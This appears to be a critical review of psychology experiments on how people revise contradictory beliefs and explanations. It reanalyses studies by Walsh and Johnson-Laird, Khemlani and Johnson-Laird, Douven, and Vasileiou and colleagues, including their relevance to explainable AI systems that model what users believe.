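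The answers also depended strongly on the explanation. When an explanation revised the fact, participants denied the related belief 65% of the time in the second experiment and 85% in the third. When it revised the rule, they did so only 7% and 23% of the time. The explanatory hypothesis predicts this pattern, though the pattern does not prove that the explanation came first.

The preference for revising the rule was much weaker than in the first experiment. On problems of the same form, participants had revised the rule in 78% of explanations and the fact in 15%. The figures were now 58% and 40%, and then 52% and 46%. The participants were different, and the question about iron may have drawn attention to the diet as the common source of both results. Still, a preference that almost disappears when researchers add one or two questions is weak evidence for a general claim about which statement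 people give up.

### Counting the violations again

Walsh and Johnson-Laird report that participants violated minimalism on 84% of trials in the second experiment and 91% in the third. They counted an answer as a violation if the explanation revised the rule, if the participant denied the related belief, or both. In the second experiment, participants revised the rule on 58% of trials, and on another 26% they revised the fact but denied the related belief.

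Most of these answers count as violations because the scoring rests on the assumption that revising a rule is never minimal. If we count the truth values that change in a model of John's situation, the smallest revision is that the diet did not work for John but he has enough iron, because only his weight loss changes from true to false. The published scoring treats this answer as a violation, although it made up 27% of answers in the second experiment and 15% in the third. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) reused the three kinds of problem and supplied the explanations themselves. They concede that the standard theory of belief bases treats rejecting the rule and rejecting the fact as equally valid.

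The next table recalculates the rates from the published percentages, without assuming anything about whether revising a rule is a large change.

| What counts as a violation | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the rule or denying the related belief (as published) | 84% | 91% |
| Denying the related belief | 30% | 51% |
| Denying the related belief or becoming unsure of it | 67% | 84% |
| Denying it or becoming unsure of it after revising only the other rule | 31% | 37% |

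Counting only denials lowers the rate by 54 percentage points in the second experiment and 40 in the third. Walsh and Johnson-Laird compared their rates with the 67% they would expect if answers were spread evenly over the six combinations of explanation and answer. The same reasoning gives an expected rate of 33% for denials, and the rate in the second experiment is no higher than that. The 1% of people who denied a belief after a confirming fact is a better baseline, because nobody would expect a third of people to deny a belief at random.

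The published scoring is lenient in one way, because it does not count it as a violation of minimalism when someone gives up the fact and answers "maybe" about the iron. Walsh and Johnson-Laird themselves say that a minimalist should keep the belief about the iron. Only 4% of answers in the second experiment and none in the third rejected the fact and still accepted the related belief, as they say minimalism requires. The third row of the table is the fairest test of the view that people keep every belief they consistently can, and by that test most answers violated minimalism.

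Khemlani and Johnson-Laird later cited the 2009 study as evidence against minimalism, but wrote in the same article that they knew of no study that had tested whether people reject more information than consistency requires. The 2009 study's second and third experiments came close to testing this, but that is hard to see from the published rates, which combine denials of the related belief with revisions of the rule.

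### When a belief loses its only support

Most people who denied that John had enough iron had also decided that he did not follow the diet. The diet was the only reason the problem gave them to believe that he had enough iron, so according to the foundations theory they should have stopped believing it.

Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, treats AGM as the main example of the coherence theory, but even AGM lets you give up the belief. He recounts an example from Gärdenfors in which you believe that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and therefore that he is wearing his hat. You then give up the belief that it is raining. You keep the belief about the hat if you think Oscar would wear it anyway, but give it up if you think rain is his only reason for wearing it. In AGM, the difference comes from entrenchment. In the second case, "if it isn't raining,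 Oscar isn't wearing his hat" is more firmly entrenched than "if it isn't raining, he is wearing it anyway".

The loss of support on its own justifies the answer "maybe" but not "no". To deny that John has enough iron, a participant needs a further belief, of the kind shown by an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's two beliefs are independent. Bob expects her to vote for the subsidy because he believes she will do so if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote in favour, while Bob concludes that she won't.

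Bob has changed his beliefs no more than he needed to. He has kept his belief about how Ms. Smith decides, but it now implies the opposite of what it did before. The same is true of a participant who thinks that John would lack iron without the diet. This does not follow from the statement that the diet supplies iron, but people may read the statement that way or already believe it.

Whether such a belief is sensible depends on the subject matter. John could get iron from other food, so it is rash to conclude that he lacks it. But under another pair of rules, if a match is struck, it produces light and gives off smoke. If the match produced no light because nobody struck it, it is sensible to conclude that it gave off no smoke.

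The third experiment added four pairs of rules. In one pair, heavy rain makes a football pitch muddy and leaves puddles on the footpath. In another, wind makes chimes jingle and moves clothes on a line. These effects seldom occur without their usual cause, which may be one reason participants denied the related belief more often than in the second experiment. The published percentages combine all the rules, so they do not separate reasonable denials from rash ones.

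The answers of people who kept the fact are harder to reconcile with minimalism. They had revised only the rule about weight, so they still had both reasons for believing that John had enough iron, namely that he followed the diet and that the diet supplies iron. Yet 53% of them in the second experiment and 71% in the third denied the related belief or became unsure of it. Neither the coherence theory nor the foundations theory requires this change, at least based on the statements in the problem.

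Walsh and Johnson-Laird suggest that an explanation can disable both rules, as it might for someone who attributes John's weight to how his body absorbs food. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, report findings by Park and Sloman that support the general idea. People who knew that someone smoked thought lung damage was more likely if they also learned that the person had damaged blood vessels, because cell damage could cause both. Learning that smoking had put the person under financial strain made no difference, because smoking causes financial strain through a different mechanism.

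People also link the effects of a common cause more closely than they should. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, describes experiments in which students learned, for example, that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. When told that an economy had low interest rates, they thought a small trade deficit was less likely if retirement savings were not high. If each effect depends only on interest rates, the savings should make no difference. Rehder counts more than a dozen studies that have found this kind of error.

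In Rehder's account, people first imagine cases where the cause and both effects are all present or all absent, and then consider too few of the mixed cases. If so, they may doubt that John has enough iron because they think of the diet as either working or not working, without having any particular explanation for his weight. Walsh and Johnson-Laird could have tested this by sorting the written explanations by whether they would also stop the diet from supplying iron. If the explanations cause the doubt, it should occur mostly among people whose explanations would affect both his weight and his iron.

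A less confident answer can also be right when people are unsure which statement is false. Among the 110 people who say they are on the diet, 80 (73%) have enough iron. Among the 30 who have not lost weight, only 16 (53%) do. A participant who thought John might not have followed the diet, but wrote that the diet does not work for everyone, would have good reason to answer "maybe".

### Rules that seldom fail

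In the fourth experiment, Walsh and Johnson-Laird varied how easy it would be to find an explanation, but did not ask for one. They wrote six pairs of rules. Both rules in a pair had the same cause, but one had few disabling conditions and the other had many. For example, if a TV is on, it consumes energy, and little can prevent that. If a TV is on, it also shows a picture, but a fault or a missing signal could easily prevent that.

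Walsh and Johnson-Laird randomly assigned 25 Princeton students to two groups. One group learned that the TV was on but there was no picture, so the rule with many disabling conditions had failed. These students then said whether the TV had consumed energy. The other group learned that the TV had consumed no energy and said whether there was a picture.

Minimalism, as Walsh and Johnson-Laird describe it, predicts that both groups will accept the other rule's consequence, because the number of disabling conditions doesn't affect how many beliefs a revision changes. The explanatory hypothesis predicts that the groups will differ. A missing picture is easy to explain, so people can keep believing that the TV was on and conclude that it consumed energy. A TV that was on but consumed no energy is hard to explain, so people should decide that it was off and that there was no picture. The table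 shows the percentage of each answer.

| Does the other rule's consequence hold? | Contradicted rule had many disabling conditions | Contradicted rule had few disabling conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57 | 21 |
| Maybe | 11 | 32 |
| No | 32 | 47 |

The difference was statistically significant. A minimalist who accepts AGM would expect it, though Walsh and Johnson-Laird call it inexplicable on a minimalist account. People hold a rule more firmly if little can stop it from working, as Elio's ratings of causal rules suggest. If such a rule conflicts with a fact, they will tend to give up the fact, and the conclusions that depended on it lose their support. If the rule often fails, they will tend to give it up and keep the fact and its other consequences.

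The two groups also answered different questions. The group with the higher rate of acceptance judged whether a consequence followed from a rule with few disabling conditions, while the other group did so for a rule with many. People would probably be more willing to conclude that a TV consumed energy than that it showed a picture, even if nothing had contradicted either rule. Neither group answered the questions without a contradiction, so the results do not show how much of the difference would have appeared without one.

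People know that a TV screen cannot show a picture without using energy, so in the TV problem "no" is the only reasonable answer for the group that learned that the TV used none. The other group could reasonably give a different answer, because a TV without a picture can still use energy. To isolate the effect of disabling conditions, the researchers could have asked both groups about the same third consequence, such as whether the TV was warm, and varied only which of the other two rules had failed.

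Walsh and Johnson-Laird also did not ask the students what they thought had gone wrong. They say that people in the group with few disabling conditions presumably rejected the fact, but this experiment provides no direct evidence of that. The explanatory hypothesis also does not account for the 32% in the other group who said no, since these students could easily have explained the contradiction and kept everything that supported the consequence.

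### People who explained and people who did not

The second experiment directly compared explaining a contradiction with not explaining it. Some students explained the contradictions in the first of two blocks of problems and only answered the question about the related belief in the second, while the others did the reverse. Students who had already explained several contradictions might have kept doing so silently in the second block, so the fairest comparison is between the two groups in the first block.

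Students who had written an explanation denied the related belief in 23% of answers, compared with 44% for those who had not. If people make larger changes because they explain, the students asked for an explanation should have denied it more often, or equally often if everyone explains contradictions anyway. Walsh and Johnson-Laird suggest that explaining made the students more aware of other possibilities, so they answered "maybe" more often.

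Writing an explanation therefore seems to have made people's revisions smaller in one respect. Answering "maybe" only suspends the belief that John has enough iron, which is a smaller change than replacing it with its opposite. But people who gave either answer had stopped believing it. If explaining only shifted people from denial to "maybe", it did not help anyone keep the belief.

The difference may have arisen because the question "Why?" led students to think of disabling conditions, which let them keep believing that John had followed the diet. Students who did not have to explain may have reasoned more mechanically that he did not lose weight, so he did not follow the diet, so he does not have enough iron. The last step is tempting but logically invalid, and it takes no account of why the contradiction arose. Walsh and Johnson-Laird could not check this, because the students who gave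 no explanation never said whether they had rejected the rule or the fact.

Another possibility is that the students who explained spent longer on each problem. The experiment did not include a control group that did another task with the same material, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird did in their later studies of how explaining makes inconsistencies harder to notice.

The result is fragile because each group had only about 15 students, each answering four problems, and the difference was borderline significant (p was about .05). Walsh and Johnson-Laird report the comparison only for the first block, so it is unclear whether the difference lasted into the second. Denials after an explanation were more common in the second block. They made up 30% of answers after an explanation across both blocks, so if the rate in the first block was 23%, the rate in the second must have been about 37%. The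 students who explained in the second block had first answered without explaining, and they may have kept answering in much the same way.

Explaining also does not always keep denials rare. Participants in the third experiment explained every contradiction and denied the related belief in 51% of answers. That experiment used different students and some different rules. It also had no group that answered without explaining, so we do not know whether the rate would have been higher without explanations.

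Denials were most common among the students who had not been asked for an explanation, which is a problem for the explanatory hypothesis. Its defenders can say that those students explained the contradiction silently, but then they have to say why silent explanations would lead to more denials than written ones.

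## Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's experiments on chains of events

In 2015 Khemlani and Johnson-Laird reported three experiments on related beliefs, using stories instead of rules. In one three-sentence story, David put a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsed, and the vase broke. Participants then read that David did not put a book on the shelf and, without being asked to explain anything, judged whether the other events had happened.

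Most readers will infer that the book made the shelf collapse and that the collapse broke the vase, although neither is explicit in the story. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird also wrote control stories about unconnected events. In one, Robert heard a creak in the hall closet, the faucet dripped, and the lawn sprinklers started.

Strict minimalism predicts the same answers for both kinds of story. The news about the book contradicts only the first sentence, and a shelf can collapse for other reasons, so participants can consistently keep believing the other two sentences. Unlike the last statement in Elio and Pelletier's chain problem, these sentences also have independent support, because the narrator reports each event separately. Even a minimalist who accepts the foundations theory should therefore still believe that the shelf collapsed.

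Khemlani and Johnson-Laird expected a "domino effect" instead. If people think the book caused the collapse, they should doubt the collapse once they learn that there was no book, and then doubt that the vase broke.

### Doubt that spreads forwards

In the first experiment, 32 people recruited online each answered 18 yes-or-no questions. When the news contradicted the first event, they still accepted the other two events 25% of the time in causal stories and 89% of the time in control stories.

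Some questions were about the contradicted event, such as whether David had put the book on the shelf. Participants said yes to these 13% of the time, so some answers were probably careless. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird also worried that such odd questions made people trust the stories less, so they left them out of the second experiment, which had 20 participants. In the third, 24 participants rated how likely each event was, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely). The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers in the first two experiments and the average ratings in the third.

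| Event contradicted | Event judged | Exp. 1, causal | Exp. 1, control | Exp. 2, causal | Exp. 2, control | Exp. 3, causal | Exp. 3, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 21% | 80% | 15% | 95% | −1.77 | 1.58 |
| First | Third | 30% | 100% | 20% | 95% | −1.46 | 1.46 |
| Second | Third | 26% | 73% | 20% | 80% | −1.92 | 1.50 |
| Second | First | 84% | 86% | 80% | 100% | 0.33 | 1.50 |
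| Third | First | 85% | 83% | 90% | 95% | 0.42 | 1.75 |
| Third | Second | 77% | 85% | 70% | 100% | −0.04 | 1.38 |

The first three rows show the domino effect. People rejected most later events in the causal stories and accepted most of them in the control stories.

In the first experiment, learning that an event had not happened hardly made people doubt the events before it. People who learned that the shelf had not collapsed were almost as likely to believe the earlier event involving the book as people were to believe the matching event in a control story. The second experiment found somewhat more doubt about earlier events, but each of its percentages represents only 20 answers. The effect is clear in the ratings, where earlier events scored about 1.3 points lower in causal stories than in control stories, and later events scored 3.2 points lower. A yes-or-no question misses a drop of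 1.3 points because someone who goes from almost certain to fairly confident still answers yes.

The ratings also suggest that people did more than suspend judgement about the later events. The averages were well below zero, but they should have been near zero if people had merely become unsure. On average, people thought the shelf had probably not collapsed, although the narrator had said it had.

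### When the cause did not happen

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird conclude that people changed their beliefs more than they needed to because they wanted a plausible causal story. Minimalists usually treat a belief as something a person either keeps or gives up. If belief comes in degrees, the domino effect may just be sound reasoning about probability, a simpler explanation that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird do not discuss. A shelf is less likely to collapse if nobody has put a book on it, so anyone who learns that there was no book should be less confident that the shelf collapsed.

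The standard principle for changing degrees of belief is Bayes' rule. Your new confidence in a hypothesis should equal the probability you already gave it on the assumption that the new evidence is true. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

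Suppose, for illustration, that the shelf has a 0.6 chance of collapsing if David puts the book on it and a 0.05 chance if he does not. Suppose also that the narrator is ten times as likely to report a collapse if there was one as if there was not.

| | Chance of a collapse before the report | Odds before | Odds after | Belief in the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the book | 0.6 | 1.5 | 15 | 0.94 |
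| Without the book | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Someone who follows Bayes' rule is therefore almost certain of the collapse if there was a book, but thinks it unlikely if there was not. Without the book, this person would answer no if asked whether the collapse happened. They give the narrator's report the same weight in both cases, so they have not carelessly lost information. They answer no because the collapse was much less probable to begin with without the book.

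Bayes' rule, with the same numbers, also explains why doubt spreads mostly forwards. Suppose you initially thought there was a 0.5 probability that David would put a book on the shelf, and the narrator's report that he did also has a likelihood ratio of 10. Your probability that he did should then be 0.99 if you know the shelf collapsed and 0.81 if you know it didn't. Shelves often hold an extra book without collapsing, so the lack of a collapse is only weak evidence that he didn't add one. The rule therefore predicts a large forward effect and a small backward one, which is roughly the pattern in the ratings.

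It may not predict as much forward doubt as people showed, however, because the calculation so far leaves out the vase, and a broken vase is evidence that the shelf collapsed. Suppose the vase has a 0.6 chance of breaking if the shelf collapses and a 0.05 chance otherwise, and that the narrator's report about the vase is independent evidence, as reliable as the other reports. Belief in the collapse is then 0.70 without the book, not 0.34. This is still lower than with the book (0.99), so some doubt is reasonable, but the better answer to a yes-or-no question is now yes, whereas most participants said no.

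The participants may have had good reason to doubt the later events, if the narrator's mistake about the book made them trust the other two reports less. If each of those reports has a likelihood ratio of only 3, belief in the collapse falls to 0.24. The probabilistic objection therefore shows that doubting the later events is not in itself excessive. We can't tell whether people doubted them by the right amount, because nobody asked the participants how likely they thought a collapse was with and without the book, or how much they trusted the narrator.

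### What the control stories rule out

General distrust of the narrator cannot explain the domino effect by itself. If people stopped believing a narrator who had got one thing wrong, they would also have rejected the dripping faucet and the sprinklers. The control stories also rule out carelessness and discomfort with contradictions, since both kinds of story contained a contradiction.

But mild distrust could still have contributed, because it matters more for unlikely events. Dripping faucets are common, so suppose you thought beforehand that the faucet was as likely as not to drip. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 would then make you 75% sure that it did, and you would answer yes. An equally trustworthy report would still leave you doubting a collapse with no apparent cause, because such a collapse is unlikely to begin with. Other causal stories also describe things that seldom happen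 by themselves, such as a gun firing or a light bulb bursting, whereas the control stories are about common events, such as dogs barking and clocks striking.

Participants may have somewhat distrusted the control stories, since they rated the events' likelihood at only about 1.5 on average, on a scale that went up to 3. But every story contained a contradiction, so we don't know how likely participants would have thought the events if the narrator had made no mistake.

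A better control story would keep the shelf and the vase but replace the book with the creak in Robert's closet. Participants would know of no reason for the shelf to collapse, whether they learned that Robert heard no creak or that there was no book. By Bayes' rule, they should doubt the collapse about equally in the two stories. If they doubted it more after learning that there was no book, losing an explanation would have an effect beyond making the event improbable.

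The wording of some of the causal stories is also a problem. In one, Fred threw a water balloon at George, the balloon hit him, and he was drenched. If Fred did not throw a balloon, it is unclear what "the balloon" in the second sentence refers to, so people who also reject that sentence are revising their beliefs little more than consistency requires. The shelf story does not have this problem, but the published results combine all six causal stories.

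Both accounts assume that people use what they know about causes. A Bayesian needs this knowledge to estimate how often shelves collapse with and without extra books. The accounts differ on whether people reason with probabilities. Johnson-Laird's research group holds that people interpret causal claims in terms of what is possible. The group's summary *Reasoning about cause and effect*, adapted from Johnson-Laird and Khemlani (2017), supports this view with findings that people infer a cause from a single observation and reject a causal claim because of a single counterexample. Researchers could compare the two accounts by varying how often an effect occurs without its usual cause. If people follow Bayes' rule, the domino effect should shrink gradually as other causes become more common.

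### Explanations and degrees of belief

If people only follow probabilities, whether a hypothesis is a good explanation affects their beliefs only when good explanations are also more probable. The philosophers Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach tested this in a setting where they could calculate the correct probability. Their experiment involved no contradictions or causal chains, so it is evidence about how explanation affects belief in general, but not directly about the domino effect.

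Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, used data from interviews that Schupbach had conducted with 26 people. Each person saw two urns, urn A with 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it one at a time. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far and then judged how likely it was that the balls came from urn A.

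If the first ball is black, for example, the correct probability of urn A is 0.67, because a black ball is twice as likely to come from urn A as from urn B. The correct probabilities accounted for 83% of the variation in people's judgments. Adding the ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90%, a far larger improvement than Douven and Schupbach would expect just from adding more predictors. They had first reported this comparison in *The role of explanatory considerations in updating* (2015). When two hypotheses had the same correct probability, people tended to believe more strongly in the one they thought explained the draws better.

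The researchers measured the ratings but did not manipulate them, so the ratings may not have influenced the probability estimates. A participant who overestimates how much a run of black balls favours urn A will probably rate urn A as an excellent explanation and also give it too high a probability. The rating would then help to predict the probability estimate even if both came from the same mistake.

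Douven (2020), in *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?*, considers the related objection that people try to follow Bayes' rule but make random errors when they estimate probabilities from memory. Douven replies that participants had a picture of the urns in front of them throughout, and that random errors would not correlate with their ratings of the explanations. The second reply does not work if the same error affects both the probability estimates and the ratings.

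Douven and Schupbach also replaced people's ratings with measures of explanatory quality calculated from the probabilities, which individual mistakes cannot affect. The improvement was then much smaller, from 83% to 86% at best. The best result came from a measure proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E), where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. But the two urns were equally likely at the start, so when E is all the draws so far, this measure is just the logarithm of twice the correct probability of H and adds no information to it. Including it may have helped only because the relationship between people's judgments and the correct probabilities is curved, which could happen for reasons unrelated to explanation.

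Experiments on jury decisions avoid this problem because the researchers varied how easy it was to construct an explanation. *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (Douven, 2020) describes Pennington and Hastie's finding that people were more likely to judge a defendant guilty when the evidence came in an order that made it easy to piece together a story of the crime. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not matter unless the order itself is informative.

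### Whether a bonus for explanation can be rational

Douven argues that people who favour good explanations in this way are not necessarily irrational. In one version of the idea, you start as in Bayes' rule, by multiplying each hypothesis's old probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. You then add a fixed bonus to the result for the best explanation and rescale all the results to sum to 1. After a black ball from the urns, a bonus of 0.05 would raise the probability of urn A from 0.67 to 0.69.

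A well-known argument against such rules is that anyone who uses one can be led to accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Douven answers that a disadvantage can be worth accepting if the rule brings a large enough benefit. Another argument is that, judged by your current beliefs, Bayes' rule gives you the most accurate beliefs you can expect after the next piece of evidence. Douven replies that people may care more about long-run accuracy or about reaching the truth quickly.

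Douven thinks the benefit is speed. In computer simulations, the task was to work out which of eleven possible biases a coin had, from always landing tails to always landing heads. With a bonus of 0.05 for the bias closest to the observed frequency of heads, belief in the true bias usually passed 0.9 sooner than under Bayes' rule. For a coin that always landed heads, it took 14 tosses instead of 23. For most biases, the beliefs were slightly less accurate on average, but the difference was not significant.

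Speed alone is a poor reason to adopt a rule. Someone who became certain of whichever bias best matched the first ten tosses would be even faster when they were right. But a fair coin lands heads exactly five times in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time, so they would usually become certain of something false if the coin were fair.

Douven therefore simulated a case in which speed and accuracy both matter. Intensive-care doctors received one test result after another and treated a patient once they were 90% sure of the diagnosis. Both waiting and giving the wrong treatment raised the risk of death. Some doctors followed Bayes' rule, and others one of three rules that favoured good explanations. After each round, the half whose patients had the best chances of survival stayed in the simulation and were copied. Over 100 rounds, the doctors who followed Bayes' rule consistently died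 out. The simple bonus was the most successful rule, but only when the bonus was about 0.01. Doctors who used much larger bonuses did badly.

These results show that a small bonus can help someone who has to be 90% sure before acting. But a doctor who follows Bayes' rule could treat a patient at 80% if waiting were more dangerous than risking a wrong diagnosis. All the simulated doctors had the same fixed threshold, so the bonus may have helped mainly by making them act sooner. A lower threshold could have done the same without making anyone more confident than the evidence justified.

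## Vasileiou and colleagues' experiments with given explanations

In the experiments so far, participants either found their own explanation for a contradiction or revised their beliefs without being asked for one. Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) supplied the explanation in two of their three experiments, so their study is the most direct test of what people do when someone else explains a contradiction to them.

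Vasileiou and colleagues ran their experiments to inform the design of AI systems that explain their decisions. One approach to designing such systems, called model reconciliation, gives the system a model of what the user believes about a task. Suppose a delivery robot takes a long route because it has detected a blocked corridor, and the user, who doesn't know about the blockage, thinks the robot has made a mistake. The system compares its own model with the user's and tells the user that the corridor is blocked. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), such explanations aim to give the user as few updates as necessary. The system also has to represent the user's false beliefs, as *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out for robots that help people at close quarters.

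But a short message does not guarantee a small revision. A user who is told that the corridor is blocked might also conclude that the lift next to it is out of order. If the system has added only the blocked corridor to its model of the user, that model is now wrong. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that AI agents keep an explicit, revisable model of each person they work with, including the evidence for it and how uncertain it is. To keep such a model accurate after giving an explanation, an agent has to predict how people revise their beliefs.

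### Self-generated and given explanations

Vasileiou and colleagues used the three kinds of problem from Walsh and Johnson-Laird's first experiment. The table gives an example of each, with the explanation that participants read in the second experiment.

| Kind of problem | Rules and fact | Contradicting information | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | If a drink contains sugar, it gives you energy. This drink contains sugar. | It doesn't give you energy. | If a person has metabolic disorders, a sugary drink may not provide energy. |
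| Two rules, one contradicted | If people are worried, they find it difficult to concentrate. If people are worried, they have insomnia. Alice was worried. | Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. | If people have effective coping strategies, they may still be able to concentrate when worried. |
| Two rules, both contradicted | If a match is struck, it produces light. If a match is struck, it gives off smoke. Mary struck a match. | The match produced no light and no smoke. | If the match is wet, it will do neither. |

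In the first experiment, 62 people recruited online each explained nine contradictions, three of each kind. The researchers scored an explanation as non-minimal if it implied changing or discarding a rule, for example by describing a disabling condition. They scored it as minimal if it implied that the fact was or might be false.

In the second experiment, 60 people read the same nine problems, each with an explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues chose the explanations from the most plausible disabling conditions that participants in the first experiment had come up with. They told participants the explanations came from a trustworthy source, so that people would not reject them. Participants then wrote which statements they would keep, discard or alter. An answer counted as minimal if it discarded or altered the fact, and as non-minimal if it discarded or altered a rule or changed more than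 two statements.

| Scored as non-minimal | Exp. 1, self-generated explanation | Exp. 2, given explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 82% | 79% |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 87% | 91% |
| Two rules, both contradicted | 81% | 86% |
| All problems | 83% | 86% |

The first experiment confirms that people who have to explain a contradiction usually revise the rule. Walsh and Johnson-Laird's volunteers did so less often when both rules were contradicted, but there was hardly any such drop in this experiment. The result weakens the evidence that people find contradictions of two rules harder to explain than a contradiction of one.

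The preference was only about two percentage points stronger overall in the second experiment than in the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it was weaker on problems with one rule. Vasileiou and colleagues nevertheless describe it as even stronger in the second experiment.

The percentages also leave out about a tenth of the answers in each experiment. In the second, the researchers classified 483 of the 540 answers and excluded the rest because they were too vague or did not restore consistency, for example when the participant kept every statement. But someone who keeps the rule about sugar may have understood it all along as a rule with exceptions, in which case there was no inconsistency to resolve. If all 57 excluded answers were of this kind, the share of non-minimal revisions would fall from 86% to 76%.

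### What the scoring assumes

Like Walsh and Johnson-Laird, the researchers assumed that revising a rule is a larger change than revising a fact because rules carry more information. They acknowledge that kernel revision, a theory of belief bases that Sven Ove Hansson introduced in 1994, does not make this assumption.

A kernel is a set of statements that contradict each other, where removing any one of them ends the contradiction. In the first problem in the table, the kernel consists of the rule about sugar, the fact that this drink contains sugar, and the news that it gives you no energy. In kernel revision, you must remove at least one statement from each kernel and nothing outside the kernels. If you accept the news, you must therefore discard the rule, the fact, or both, and the theory doesn't specify which.

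By this standard, a participant who discards only the rule about sugar has not revised excessively. A revision goes beyond what kernel revision allows only if it changes a statement outside the kernel, such as the rule about insomnia in the problem about Alice. We cannot tell from the published percentages how often this happened, because an answer that changed only the rule about concentration also counted as non-minimal.

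The scoring also counts altering a rule the same as discarding it. A participant who only adds "unless you have a metabolic disorder" to the rule about sugar gets the same score as one who rejects the rule.

### Explanations that already conflict with the rule

In the second experiment, the explanations largely determined which statement participants would revise. In John's case, the explanation was that following a particular diet may not result in weight loss if people have metabolic imbalances. Anyone who accepts this and knows that some people with metabolic imbalances go on diets can no longer believe that everyone who follows the diet loses weight. They have to revise that rule whether or not John followed the diet.

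Giving up the fact that John followed the diet would therefore not be enough. It would resolve the conflict with the news about his weight, but Anna's rule would still conflict with the explanation. If she instead adds an exception to the rule for people with metabolic imbalances, and supposes that John is one of them, she resolves both conflicts by changing one statement. Vasileiou and colleagues scored this change as non-minimal, although it is the smallest one that accounts for everything she has been told.

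The figure of 86% may thus mainly reflect people's belief in a source described as trustworthy. The researchers could have tested whether the explanation determines which belief changes by giving some participants an explanation that targets the fact, for example that John gave up the diet after two days. The explanation would clearly be guiding the revision if people then mostly kept the rule, but would have little to do with their preference if they still revised it.

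None of the nine explanations states that its condition was met in the case at hand. For example, participants learned that wet matches don't light, but not that Mary's match was wet. They had to add this themselves before the explanation could account for what happened. Someone who did not would have gained only a general reason to doubt the rule. The study did not record whether participants made this addition, because it scored only changes to the original statements.

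### Charlie, Diana and insomnia

In an earlier paper, *Explanation-based Belief Revision*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) proposed a formal theory of how people revise their beliefs when they receive an explanation. In their example, you believe that Charlie and Diana are both worried, that if Charlie is worried he has insomnia, and that the same is true of Diana. You then learn that Charlie does not have insomnia. The explanation is that he has good coping strategies, and that if he is worried but has such strategies, he does not have insomnia.

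Four beliefs now conflict: Charlie is worried, he has coping strategies, worry gives him insomnia, and worry combined with coping strategies does not. Vasileiou and Yeoh first apply a theory that Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari published in 2002, which extends kernel revision to explanations. It lets you resolve the conflict by giving up any of the four beliefs. For example, you could decide that Charlie has no coping strategies and still believe that he has insomnia. But you can't give up the rule about Diana, because it isn't part of the conflict.

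Vasileiou and Yeoh's own theory uses what they call an explanation-guided operator, a procedure that takes your old beliefs and an explanation and returns a new set of beliefs. You first add the explanation to your old beliefs. You then remove some set of beliefs, subject to two conditions: the beliefs that remain must be consistent, and they must still imply the thing explained, which here is that Charlie does not have insomnia. In symbols,

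B ⊙ E = (B ∪ E) \ S

where B is the set of old beliefs, E is the explanation and S is the set of beliefs you remove.

In the example, you can conclude that Charlie does not have insomnia only if you keep the beliefs that he is worried, that he has coping strategies, and that the two together prevent insomnia. The rule that worry gives Charlie insomnia therefore has to go. This leaves four possible revisions:

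- You give up only the rule about Charlie.
- You also give up the rule about Diana.
- You also give up the belief that Diana is worried.
- You also give up both beliefs about Diana.

The first revision is the minimal one, which a minimalist who accepts the explanation would also make. The theory differs from minimalism only in allowing the other three, and it does not predict when people will choose them. Vasileiou and Yeoh say that what people give up depends on their existing beliefs, skepticism and openness to new information, but they leave these influences to future work.

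The operator also allows too many revisions. If you believed that Paris is in France, you could drop that belief when you learned about Charlie, because your remaining beliefs would still be consistent and would still imply that he does not have insomnia. Such a permissive theory is compatible with nearly any answer from participants, so the finding that people often make large revisions gives it little support. To explain why someone would doubt the rule about Diana but not the location of Paris, the theory would need an account of which beliefs an explanation is relevant to. An obvious possibility is that people doubt the rule about Diana because she may have coping strategies too.

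The operator is too restrictive in another respect. Under one of its postulates, inclusion, every belief you end up with must be either an old belief or part of the explanation. Anna violates this if she changes her rule to "if you follow this diet, you lose weight, unless you have a metabolic imbalance", because the amended rule is neither. The experiments invited participants to alter statements as well as discard them, but the operator can only discard them.

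Vasileiou and Yeoh write that their findings strongly support the possibility of giving up the rule about Diana. Their two experiments could not have shown this, because each rule was about people or things in general and participants had no separate statement about someone like Diana to keep or discard. The third experiment in the 2025 study did include such statements.

### The same data in two papers

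Most of the data in the 2024 paper are the same as those in the 2025 study, so it is not an independent confirmation of the later paper. In one experiment in the 2024 paper, 62 people explained nine contradictions, and the counts are identical to those of the first experiment in the 2025 study (416 non-minimal explanations and 83 minimal ones). The counts in the 2024 paper's second experiment also match those in the 2025 study for the two kinds of problem that both papers report.

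| Exp. 2, non-minimal and minimal revisions | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | – | 131 and 34 |
| Two rules, one contradicted | 148 and 14 | 148 and 14 |
| Two rules, both contradicted | 134 and 22 | 134 and 22 |

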